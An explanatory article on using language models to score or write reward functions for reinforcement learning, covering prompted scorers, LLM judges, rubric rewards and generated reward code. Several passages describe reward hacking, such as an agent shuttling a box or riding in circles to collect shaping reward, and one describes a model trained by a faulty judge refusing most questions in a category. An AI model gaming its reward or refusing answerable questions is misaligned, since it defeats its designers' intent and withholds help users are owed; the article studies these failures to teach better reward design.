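# Using language models to write or score rewards for reinforcement learning

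## The reward problem and three ways a pretrained model can help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number, the reward. In a well-known early success with deep neural networks, in 2015, an agent reached human-level play on Atari games from the pixels on the screen (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*). A game comes with a score that can serve as the reward, but most tasks don't, so somebody has to supply one. Usually an expert writes a formula, or people watch the agent and judge what it did.

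Both take a lot of skilled time, and since the early 2020s researchers have tried to pass much of the work to pretrained models, which are large neural networks that have already learned from huge collections of text, or of text and images. Such a model can score what the agent did, write the reward formula, or compare pictures of the results.

### Policy, episode and return

Suppose a robot has to move a box along a corridor to a mark three cells away. At each step the robot observes the state (here, the position of the box) and takes an action, which moves the box one cell forward or back. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of the states and actions in that run. The reward function turns what happened at each step into a number. Here it gives 1 when the box reaches the mark,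 which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step.

Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over the whole episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of later rewards falls. With γ = 0.9, a policy that goes straight forward collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. A policy that goes forward, back, and then forward three times takes five steps and gets a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The faster policy has the higher return even though the reward function does not include speed. A learning algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high return become more likely.

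### Sparse and shaped rewards

The reward in this example is sparse, meaning the agent receives it only on success. That causes little trouble over three cells. Over twenty cells, with twenty steps to an episode, an untrained agent that moves at random reaches the mark only if all twenty moves go forward, which happens in about one episode in a million. Every other episode has a return of 0, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

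Designers therefore add terms for partial progress, say 0.1 for every move that brings the box nearer to the mark. This is called a shaped or dense reward, and it gives the agent a signal from its first forward move. Sparse rewards are closer to what the designer means by success, but according to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), practitioners rarely use them because agents can struggle to learn from them.

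### The reward design problem

Once a designer has shaped a reward, the reward that the agent trains on is distinct from the measure of success that the designer cares about. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats the choice of reward as a problem in its own right. It evaluates a reward by applying a separate fitness function to the behaviour that the reward produces, much as evolution selects what animals enjoy by its effect on their reproductive success.

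Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a method in which a language model writes rewards, take over a formal version that Singh's group published in 2010. A reward design problem has four parts:

- a world M, made up of the possible states, the possible actions and the rule by which actions change states;
- a set of candidate reward functions;
- a learning algorithm A, which takes a reward function R and returns the policy A(R) that it learned in M;
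- a fitness function F, which gives any finished policy a single score.

The goal is to find the reward function R that maximizes F(A(R)). In the adaptation by Ma and colleagues, every part is code, the designer also supplies a sentence describing the task, and the output is a reward function written as a program.

The designer can use F only to score a policy, so testing a candidate reward properly means training an agent on it from start to finish. F could itself serve as the reward, but in the robot-hand tasks on which Ma and colleagues tested their method, F is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Using it there would bring back the sparse reward and its difficulties.

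The best reward to train on may be very different from the fitness function. Singh, Lewis and Barto used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns at random. In the version that Booth and colleagues studied, fitness is the number of steps, out of 200, that the agent spends fed. Drinking does not directly increase fitness. Yet the best reward function that Singh and his co-authors found, for a version without a time limit, gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, which amounts to a small reward for drinking.

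The best reward function also depends on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, using one standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With one of the functions, the agent stayed fed for 5,000 to 20,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. The experiment covers a single toy world, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but it is still a good reason to distrust judgments of a reward function based on reading it rather than training on it.

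### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called gaming the reward, means raising the reward without doing what the designer wanted. It doesn't require intent. The algorithm searches for policies with a high return, and sometimes the highest return comes from behavior the designer did not think of.

The standard example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. The cyclist rarely reached the goal, so they added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

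The box example shows the same thing in numbers. The agent still gets 1 for reaching the mark and 0.1 for each move nearer, with no penalty for moves away, no time limit, and γ = 0.99. Going straight to the mark earns 0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 + 0.980, or about 1.28. Moving the box forward and back forever earns 0.1 on every second step, which adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5.03. The agent that never delivers the box therefore gets about four times the return. At γ = 0.9, delivery earns more than moving back and forth (1.08 against 0.53), so a designer who tested the reward only at that setting would not see the problem.

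### Potential-based shaping

There is a way of adding guidance that cannot go wrong like this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to the form of the added reward. Their remedy starts with a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state, higher for states that seem closer to success. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

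bonus(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state of higher potential and loses that gain when it returns. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the discounted sum of the bonuses after n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is 0 at the end of an episode, this equals −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. (In an episode that never ends, the first term goes to 0 if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.) The bonuses therefore change every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the policies keep their order and the best policy under the original reward is still the best.

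For the box, let Φ be −0.1 times the number of cells left to the mark. The starting potential is −0.3, so every policy collects a total bonus of 0.3. With this bonus, going straight to the mark earns 0.3 + 0.98 = 1.28, and shuttling forever earns 0.3.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the world works, a bonus of any other form will change the best policy in at least some worlds. Their guarantee preserves the best policy under the original reward, so if that reward was wrong, the shaped version is wrong in the same way. The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns that policy, and a poor choice of Φ can slow learning down. Most shaping in practice is not potential-based. Designers add whatever terms seem helpful, and Booth and colleagues, citing earlier work, call such ad hoc shaping typically unsafe because it is likely to change which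 policy is best.

### What rewards cost when people make them

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners about how they design reward functions. The respondents came from the research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities, and all had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. Eighteen judged their attempts by watching the agent after training, and seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole in the reward, which they then closed.

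Ma and colleagues cite the same survey for a second figure, often quoted with the first, that 89% of practitioners call their rewards sub-optimal. The published answers do not support this. The closest question was whether people had observed suboptimal behaviour after training, and four of the 24 respondents said no, so at most 83% could have said yes. Respondents could tick several answers, and 31 of the 35 ticks (89%) were for some version of "yes", so the figure perhaps counts ticks instead of people. With a sample this small, the safe reading is that trial and error is the norm and that most people who use it run into trouble.

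In an experiment from the same paper, thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to set up an agent for Hungry Thirsty. They tried about four reward functions each. In the end, 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task, meaning that for some placement of food and water, the best policy under their reward was not the best policy for staying fed. One participant gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, to reward partial progress. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. The paper attributes many of these errors to a habit of rating how good each state is by itself, even though the agent adds the ratings up over time. Almost all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward.

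People can also judge behaviour directly instead of writing a formula. They may mark each episode as good or bad, or give preference labels by choosing the better of two trajectories or states. But the neural-network agents that Booth and colleagues trained on this toy grid each ran for 5,000 episodes. At ten seconds per judgement, one person would need almost 14 hours to label a single training run. A common way to reduce this work is to label a fraction of the behaviour and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the remaining labels. People still have to label that fraction, and a new task generally needs new labels.

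### Where a pretrained model can step in

Two abilities of recent models can help here. The first is in-context learning, in which a large language model takes up a new task from instructions and examples in its prompt (its input text), with no change to its weights. With a few-shot prompt, which contains a handful of worked examples, a designer who would otherwise label thousands of episodes might need to label only four or five. The second is the ability of vision-language models (VLMs) to take images and text together, which lets them answer questions about a camera image of the agent's work.

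Cao and colleagues distinguish four ways a language model can help an agent: designing the reward, processing information, helping the agent decide, and generating material such as simulated experience. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also gives reward design its own branch in its classification of 24 studies that combine reinforcement learning with language models. There are three main ways to use a language model in reward design, and the robot with its box can illustrate them all.

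**Score.** The designer writes a prompt that describes the task and includes a few episodes already judged. A program then adds a short account of the latest episode, such as "the box stopped two cells before the mark". The language model outputs yes or no, and the program converts this into a reward of 1 or 0. A model used this way is a prompted scorer, and Kwon and colleagues were among the first to train agents with one.

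The language model can **write the reward as code**. It receives the task description and a list of the simulator's variables, and writes a program that computes the reward from them, for instance from the distance between the box and the mark. The program then runs at every step without calling the model again. Eureka adds a loop in which the model revises the code after seeing how training went.

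A VLM can compare two camera images and pick the one that shows more progress on a task described in a sentence, such as "push the box to the mark". Its choices are used as preference labels to train a reward model, and the robot then learns from the reward model's predictions. RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method, works this way.

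## Scoring episodes with a prompt and a few examples

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) developed a training method in which a prompted language model scores each episode, and tested it mainly on bargaining games. Most people can recognize a stubborn or versatile negotiator but would struggle to write a formula for either. The researchers used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that newer models have long since replaced, so the accuracy figures reflect what models could do at the time, but the procedure is still in use.

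### The prompt and the training loop

The user specifies the objective once, before training starts. The prompt has four parts, and only the account of the episode changes during training:

1. a description of the task, such as the rules of the game;
2. the user's objective, either as a few judged examples or as a description in words;
3. the latest episode, written out as text;
4. a question asking whether the episode meets the objective.

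Two hand-written programs connect the prompt to the training. One, called f, turns the states and actions of the episode into text. The other, g, looks for "Yes" or "No" in the language model's answer and returns 1 or 0. With LLM standing for the language model, and the plus signs joining pieces of text, the reward is

reward = g(LLM(task + objective + f(episode) + question))

The agent plays an episode, f converts the episode to text, the language model answers the prompt, and g converts the answer to a number. The learning algorithm uses that number to adjust the policy, and the agent plays again. Any reinforcement learning algorithm works, because it receives only a number. In the rare cases where an answer contained neither of the expected words, Kwon and colleagues skipped the episode.

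Both programs are specific to the task, so the designer still has to write some code. The choice of f matters because anything f leaves out of the text cannot affect the reward.

### One prompt worked through

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any offer above zero, but people often turn down unfair offers to punish the proposer. Kwon and colleagues trained an agent to play the responder as a particular user would. One of their imagined users rejects any offer below 30% of the total.

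The prompt for this user begins with the rules of a $10 game, followed by ten judged examples. In one, the proposer offers $0.22, the responder rejects it, and the label is "Yes", meaning the outcome was desirable. In another, the responder rejects an offer of $5.79, and the label is "No". The question in each example defines a desirable outcome as one where the responder punishes selfish behaviour, but it does not mention 30%.

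Suppose the proposer offers $0.79 in the latest episode and the agent rejects it. The program f writes this in the same form as the examples, and the prompt ends with the same question. The offer is below $3, so the correct answer is "Yes", which g converts into a reward of 1. If the agent had rejected an offer of $4.50, the correct answer would have been "No" and the reward 0. Over many episodes, the agent learns to reject low offers and accept the others.

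### Results in two games

DealOrNoDeal is a longer game, with up to 100 steps. Two negotiators, Alice and Bob, divide books, hats and balls, and each has private values for the items. The agent plays Alice and must learn one of four styles. A versatile Alice never makes the same proposal twice, a stubborn one keeps repeating hers, a competitive one ends with more points than Bob, and a push-over ends with fewer. The prompt contained three example negotiations, each with a yes or no label and a short explanation.

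Kwon and colleagues wrote each objective as code and used this true reward only for evaluation. Labelling accuracy is the share of the scorer's judgements that match the true reward. Agent accuracy is the share of the trained agent's behaviour that is correct under the true reward. For comparison, they trained a small neural network on the same labelled examples and used its predictions as the reward. The table gives averages over objectives and over three training runs with different random seeds.

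| Task | Labelling accuracy: small network | Labelling accuracy: GPT-3 | Agent accuracy: small network | Agent accuracy: GPT-3 | Agent accuracy: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Results varied widely around the averages. In DealOrNoDeal, the standard deviation of agent accuracy was 0.33 with GPT-3 and 0.42 with the small network. Agents trained on the true reward weren't perfect either. The competitive ones ended more negotiations in disagreement, which leaves both sides with nothing and so fails the objective.

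In the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3 and the small network did about equally well with ten examples. With one example and an explanation, only GPT-3 stayed accurate. When the explanation was removed, GPT-3's labelling accuracy with one example fell by 31.67% on average, and agent accuracy fell by 28.8%.

The explanations in the prompts helped the language model a great deal, because they come close to stating the rules. For the user with the 30% rule, the explanation is that $0.22 is less than $3, so the responder should reject the offer. In a $10 game, that is the rule itself. In the DealOrNoDeal prompt for "stubborn", the explanation is that Alice repeatedly suggested the same proposal, which is almost word for word the definition behind the true reward. Kwon and colleagues describe their prompts as giving examples without definitions, but this is true only in a narrow sense. The small network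 took structured inputs and could not use the explanations. The comparison therefore mixes a language model's ability to learn from very few examples with its ability to apply a rule stated in plain words. A designer benefits from both, but the result is weaker evidence for learning from examples alone than it first appears.

Learning from a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode is relatively easy in both games. The Ultimatum Game has a single decision with two options. In DealOrNoDeal, Alice began as a network trained to imitate human negotiators and could therefore already negotiate before the first reward arrived. An untrained agent on a long task would get repeated zeros from a prompted scorer, as it would from any other sparse reward.

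### The "Versatile" case

For the versatile style, the small network matched GPT-3 in labelling accuracy, but the agent trained on its labels was much worse. The network output "no" in 96% of cases on average, which was usually correct because around 70% of the negotiations were not versatile.

A little algebra shows why such a scorer is useless for training. Let h be the share of good episodes to which the scorer answers "yes", and m the share of bad episodes to which it mistakenly answers "yes". If a policy produces a good episode with probability p, its average reward is

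ph + (1 − p)m = m + p(h − m)

Better behaviour raises p, but the reward rises with p only if h is larger than m. The difference h − m is the strength of the training signal, and accuracy may not reflect it at all.

If 30 of 100 negotiations are versatile, a scorer that always outputs "no" is right 70 times, but h and m are both 0, so the agent receives the same reward whatever it does. Another scorer outputs "yes" for 20 of the 30 versatile negotiations and 20 of the other 70. It is also right 70 times, but h is 0.67 and m is 0.29, so a versatile negotiation earns 0.38 more on average than one that isn't, and the agent can learn from the difference. A scorer that outputs "no" 96 times out of 100, as the small network did, would have an accuracy of 66% to 74% on this sample and a signal (h − m) of −0.06 to 0.13, depending on how many of its four "yes" outputs are right.

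A labelling accuracy of 70% means little until it is compared with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. Small differences in labelling accuracy can also lead to larger differences in the trained agent's accuracy. When Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with GPT-2, a much smaller model, labelling accuracy was 15% lower on average, and agent accuracy was 49% lower.

### A pilot with ten users

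All these tests used objectives that could be written as code, so they didn't need a language model to score episodes. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a small study without a coded objective. Ten people each picked or made up a negotiating style, such as "polite" or "ambitious". Each person looked at ten sample negotiations, chose three, and for each said whether Alice had shown the style and briefly why.

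These three examples went into the prompt for one agent. A second agent trained on the same examples with the labels flipped. The users then watched both agents in ten test negotiations and rated from 1 to 5 how well each matched the style. The agent with the correct labels averaged 3.72, and the one with flipped labels averaged 1.56.

The gap is large for a study of ten people (p < 0.001) and shows that three examples from a layperson can steer training. But the flipped agent is a weak baseline because it was trained to do the opposite of what the user asked. The study did not include an ordinary negotiating agent or one trained with the small network, so it doesn't show how much the users gained over a simpler method.

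### Choices in the prompt

A description is enough when the objective is a familiar concept. For a few simple two-player games, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 a phrase such as "total welfare" and no examples. Examples are better for personal preferences that users can't easily state. Few people know the exact percentage of the money they would be content with, but they can say which of several splits they would accept.

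For the stubborn style, the researchers also measured how much the wording of the prompt matters. Labelling accuracy was 0.97 with their original prompt and 0.58 for the small network. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare word "froward", gave an average of 0.91. New example negotiations gave 0.93, even though some of the sets had only positive or only negative labels. Changing or removing the explanations had the largest effect, with an average of 0.79, so they are probably the part of the prompt most worth improving. The task description seemed to matter little, since removing it raised labelling accuracy by 8% in one version of the Ultimatum prompt and lowered it by 4.4% in another.

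The designer also has to choose whether to describe the whole episode or only its end. The final points are enough to judge whether Alice was competitive or a push-over. Stubbornness depends on the order of her proposals, so f has to include the full negotiation. Longer descriptions were difficult for 2022 models, which tended to give too much weight to the last part of a prompt.

### What the calls cost

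A prompted scorer needs one call to the language model for every episode. In the Ultimatum Game each agent trained for 10,000 steps, and every episode lasts one step, so live scoring would have taken 10,000 calls per training run. The cost is

cost = episodes × tokens per call × price per token

where a token is a piece of a word. The prompt with ten examples has roughly 700 tokens, which makes 7 million tokens for the run. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is $7. At an assumed one second per call, made one after the other, it takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

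Kwon and colleagues avoided most of this. They had limited access to GPT-3, so they asked it about 50 proposals in advance, stored the answers, and used them as the reward throughout training. That works when the same episodes recur, but a robot rarely repeats a trajectory exactly, so stored answers would help little there. On the same assumptions, scoring 10 million episodes would cost $7,000 and take 116 days of consecutive calls. Scoring every step of a 100-step episode would cost a hundred times as much.

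DealOrNoDeal needed fewer language model calls than its length suggests. The agent trained once through 250 starting situations, which would take about 250 calls if each situation led to one negotiation. The method needs the fewest calls when the agent already has the basic skill and the reward only has to change how the agent uses it.

### When the agent is a language model

Training language models fits this description well and has become a major use of prompted scorers. The policy is a language model, and an episode can be as short as one response to one question. The episode is already text, so the designer doesn't need f. Researchers usually call the scorer a judge.

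Some of these setups closely resemble the original prompt. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge model with 1.5 billion parameters receives a mathematics problem, its correct solution, the agent's answer, and one worked example of judging. It gives a correctness score from 1 to 5, which a program rescales to a reward between 0 and 2.

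### Binary or graded answers

A score from 1 to 5 carries more information than a yes or no, and the common training algorithms for language models make good use of the difference. One of them, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and scores them all. It then compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

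Responses with a positive Aᵢ become more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the algorithm learns nothing from that prompt. With a binary reward, and a probability p that any one response succeeds, this happens with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hard prompt with a success probability of 0.1, where 43% of groups of eight are wasted because every response gets the same reward. When they trained a model to rewrite questions into better search queries, only 6.5% of groups had any variation under a binary reward. A graded reward raised this to 44%.

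Kwon and colleagues had named the binary reward as a limitation and suggested using the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible word. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does something along these lines. The judge reads a solution to a mathematics problem and has to answer "Yes" or "No". A program takes the model's raw scores for the two words, called logits, and computes the reward from them. A standard way to turn two logits into a probability of "Yes" is

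P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(no − yes))

If the judge's logits are 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", a softmax over the two gives "Yes" a probability of 0.82, which is used as the reward. The response therefore gets a higher reward than one with a probability of 0.6, although the judge would answer "Yes" to both.

Such a number is only as reliable as the judge's confidence. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges whose confidence is read this way are badly overconfident and sensitive to the order of the options. It proposes calibrating the rewards so that about 80% of the responses scored 0.8 are correct. Calibrated rewards can also be compared between prompts.

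Asking for a score directly is simpler, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps. Judges assessed answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, giving either a true-or-false verdict or a score from 0 to 10. Training on the scores produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge. The differences were mostly small, with 13 of the 16 below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

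That stronger judge was less accurate when it gave scores. In all four settings, it agreed less often with the majority vote of three larger models, which served as the standard of correctness. Having fewer ties within a group apparently made up for the extra errors. As with the versatile negotiator, a scorer's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the agent it trained would perform.

Zhang and colleagues also varied when the judge gives its reasons. Judges that gave the verdict first and a critique afterwards trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, and the advantage was clearest for the weaker judge. They suggest this is because a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. GPT-3 reasoned before it answered in the one-example Ultimatum prompts, so reasoning first is worth testing again with any new judge. A critique written after the verdict cannot influence it,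 so where verdict-first judges also beat judges that gave only a verdict, the gain must come from the different instructions in the prompt or from chance.

### Rubrics as rewards

A single score for a long answer leaves the judge to decide what counts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the judge a rubric, a checklist written for that particular question. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

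r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The formula in the reference answer gives 780 units, but the answer recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria. The calculation and the safe dose are essential (weight 1.0 each). The reason for a partial correction, the steps of the calculation, and the patient's data are important (0.7 each). One criterion is optional (0.3), and one covers a common pitfall (0.9), which is failing to warn about overcorrection. The weights add up to 5.3.

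Suppose a response calculates 780 correctly from the patient's data, recommends the whole amount at once, and meets no other criterion. Its reward is (1.0 + 0.7) / 5.3, or 0.32. This dangerous advice still earns about a third of the maximum because a sum lets good points offset a fatal error. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, though its scores are harder to trace to a particular criterion.

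They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a judge that gave a 1–10 score without a rubric, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more trustworthy because the test has fixed answers. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain there may come from the model learning to write answers that this judge scores highly.

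Another experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the information it is based on. The policies were trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response only | 23.9% |
| The response and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
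| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone and a rubric alone helped about equally. In the table, Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method differs from scoring against a reference answer by 0.3 points, though they write that it significantly surpasses it. Combining the two did clearly better than either alone and about as well as rubrics written by people, though the combination still relies on human expertise in the reference answers.

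How the criteria were weighted mattered less than whether they were relevant to the question. Removing the importance labels gave a score of 38.8%, against 37.2% with the full rubric. Four generic criteria applied to every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each one. Rubrics helped most with a weak judge. They raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

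Scoring each criterion in a rubric separately requires many more calls to the judge. Training ran for 300 steps with a batch size of 96 and 16 responses per prompt. The judge therefore scored 28,800 responses if the batch size counts responses, or 460,800 if it counts prompts. Giving each response one overall score takes one call. With an average of 7.5 criteria per question, judging each criterion separately would take 216,000 calls in the first case and about 3.5 million in the second.

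### Scorers built from expert judgements

Bansal and colleagues started from expert judgements, as the users in the negotiation pilot did, but used more of them. Subject experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries as 0, 1 or 2 and explained each grade. The researchers condensed the explanations into a judge prompt with four weighted criteria, such as whether the new query keeps the names and numbers from the original question. Before training, they checked that the judge's scores put good and bad rewrites in the same order as the experts' grades. The final reward combined the judge's score with an automatic measure of how well the search went.

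Compared with binary rewards, the trained model scored up to 6% higher on a measure of whether the top three results contain what the user needs, and up to 6.7% higher on a measure of how high it ranks. It is unclear how much the experts contributed to this gain, because the automatic part of the reward was also graded rather than binary. That part also used known correct answers, which would be missing in the specialized fields the method is meant for. The check before training used the same queries that had produced the criteria, so it is weak evidence about new queries.

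The number of judgements needed may be around a hundred. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) extracts criteria from pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other, and stops when more pairs add nothing new. On one dataset it stopped after 70 pairs, 1.5% of the data. The paper's explanation is that the human preferences in that dataset rest on a few recurring principles.

A small sample can still miss a whole category of cases. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes 814 runs that trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or decline to answer. One judge wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge refused 98% of new questions of this kind, but neither its overall accuracy nor its overall refusal rate revealed the problem. The judge's knowledge of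 individual facts hardly carried over to new questions, adding about one corrected answer per hundred. A model trained without a judge, and rewarded for the answer given by most of its own samples from before training, earned as much reward as one trained with the answer key and kept answering questions in that category.

Criteria can also go out of date as the agent changes, because a rubric written before training covers only the mistakes expected of an untrained model. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of responses during training and adds criteria for differences that the existing rubric misses. This raised scores by up to 8 percentage points on three tests of general ability, compared with training on human-written rubrics alone.

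## Writing reward code from a task description

Reward code avoids the repeated language model calls that a prompted scorer makes during training. The model writes the program before training starts, which takes one call, or a handful if the first draft needs corrections, no matter how many episodes follow.

Ma and colleagues train their agents in a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can make learning up to a thousand times faster. Waiting for a language model at each step would cancel that gain, so their prompt asks for reward code that can be compiled to run on the same processors. A designer can also read the code and change a specific line, which isn't possible with a reward model made of neural network weights. For example, if the code gives a robot a point for gripping a cube and nothing for lifting it, the designer can find that line and fix it.

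A reward program needs named state variables. It can compute the distance between a robot's hand and a box only if it is given both positions as numbers. A simulator already has them, but a real robot has to estimate them from its cameras and other sensors. Qualities that no variable captures are even harder to reward. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, give "walk gracefully" as an example of a task that is difficult even to put into words.

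### From the description to a first draft

The prompt first has to show which variables the code may use. Ma and colleagues paste the simulator's source code into the prompt, without any existing reward function. A script cuts this code down to the parts that define the state and the actions, so it fits in the prompt and does not reveal the simulator's inner workings.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an expert writes a compact outline of the environment as Python classes. The outline includes a robot's hand position, its gripper openness between 0 and 1, and a function that reports whether the gripper holds a given object. Yu and colleagues give the language model an API of a few ready-made functions instead of direct access to the variables. One function, for example, rewards bringing two named objects closer together. The model only chooses functions and fills in names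 and numbers.

The prompt then specifies what to return. In Text2Reward, the model has to explain the task step by step and then write a function that takes the robot's action and returns one number. The prompt lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, and a penalty on large actions, plus any constraints the task implies. In Eureka, the function has to return the total reward and a list of its components, which the search later uses to revise the code. The prompt also forbids input variables that the environment does not define.

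Before training, a program runs the draft reward code to see whether it crashes. To measure how often this happens, Xie and colleagues examined 100 reward functions that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote from the task description alone and 100 that it wrote with one worked example in the prompt. The model had no chance to correct its errors.

| Result | Description only | With one example |
|---|---|---|
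| Runs correctly | 87% | 90% |
| Uses an attribute of the wrong class | 6% | 4% |
| Uses an attribute that does not exist | 3% | 2% |
| Syntax error or mismatched array sizes | 3% | 3% |
| Imports the wrong library function | 1% | 1% |

Most of the errors concern which variables exist and where they belong, so a clear list of variables probably helps more than general programming advice. When Xie and colleagues returned each error message to the model and let it rewrite the code, the error rate fell from about 10% to almost zero.

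Ma and colleagues, who used the same version of GPT-4, sample 16 drafts at once instead. In every environment they tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. This is expected if the samples are independent, because even if half of all drafts crashed, all 16 would crash in only one of every 65,536 batches. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors. But a test run detects only crashes, and a draft that runs can still reward the wrong behavior.

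### What the lines of a reward program do

The following illustrative program, modelled on published examples, rewards a robot for pushing a box to a mark. All positions are in metres.

```python
import numpy as np

def compute_reward(hand_pos, box_pos, mark_pos, action):
    hand_gap = np.linalg.norm(hand_pos - box_pos)
    box_gap = np.linalg.norm(box_pos - mark_pos)
    reach = 1 - np.tanh(5 * hand_gap)
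    push = 2 * (1 - np.tanh(5 * box_gap))
    success = 5.0 if box_gap < 0.02 else 0.0
    effort = -0.01 * np.sum(action ** 2)
    total = reach + push + success + effort
    return total, {"reach": reach, "push": push,
                   "success": success, "effort": effort}
```

The function's first line names the four inputs, all of which the simulator must supply. The next two lines compute the distances from the hand to the box and from the box to the mark.

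- `reach` draws the hand towards the box. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so this term is 1 when the hand is at the box and close to 0 when it is far away. Without it, an untrained robot would get no useful signal until it happened to bump into the box.
- `push` rewards a small distance between box and mark. It counts double, because moving the box is the actual task.
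- `success` adds 5 at every step on which the box is within 2 cm of the mark.
- `effort` takes away a little for large actions, which discourages violent movements.

The last lines add up the terms and return the total with its components.

If the hand is 10 cm from the box, the box is 30 cm from the mark, and the squared actions add up to 0.5, the reward is 0.54 + 0.19 + 0 − 0.005, or about 0.72. If the robot moves the box to 10 cm from the mark and its hand stays 10 cm from the box, the reward rises to about 1.61.

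The constants matter as much as the terms. When the box is 10 cm from the mark, pushing it one centimetre nearer adds 0.08 to the reward. At one metre, the same push adds only 0.00002, far less than the effort penalty, so the reward gives the robot almost no incentive to start pushing. Changing the factor inside `push` from 5 to 1 would give a usable signal at that distance. The program also relies on the episode continuing after success. If the episode ended as soon as the box reached the mark, the robot could collect more reward by holding the box 3 cm away for a few steps. A language model writing a first draft has to guess such constants because no agent has been trained with them yet.

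### Filling in fixed terms: Language to Rewards

Yu and colleagues leave the language model little room for such mistakes. People write the terms in advance, and the model sets their targets and can switch terms off. The reward always has the form

R = −[w₁n(r₁) + w₂n(r₂) + …]

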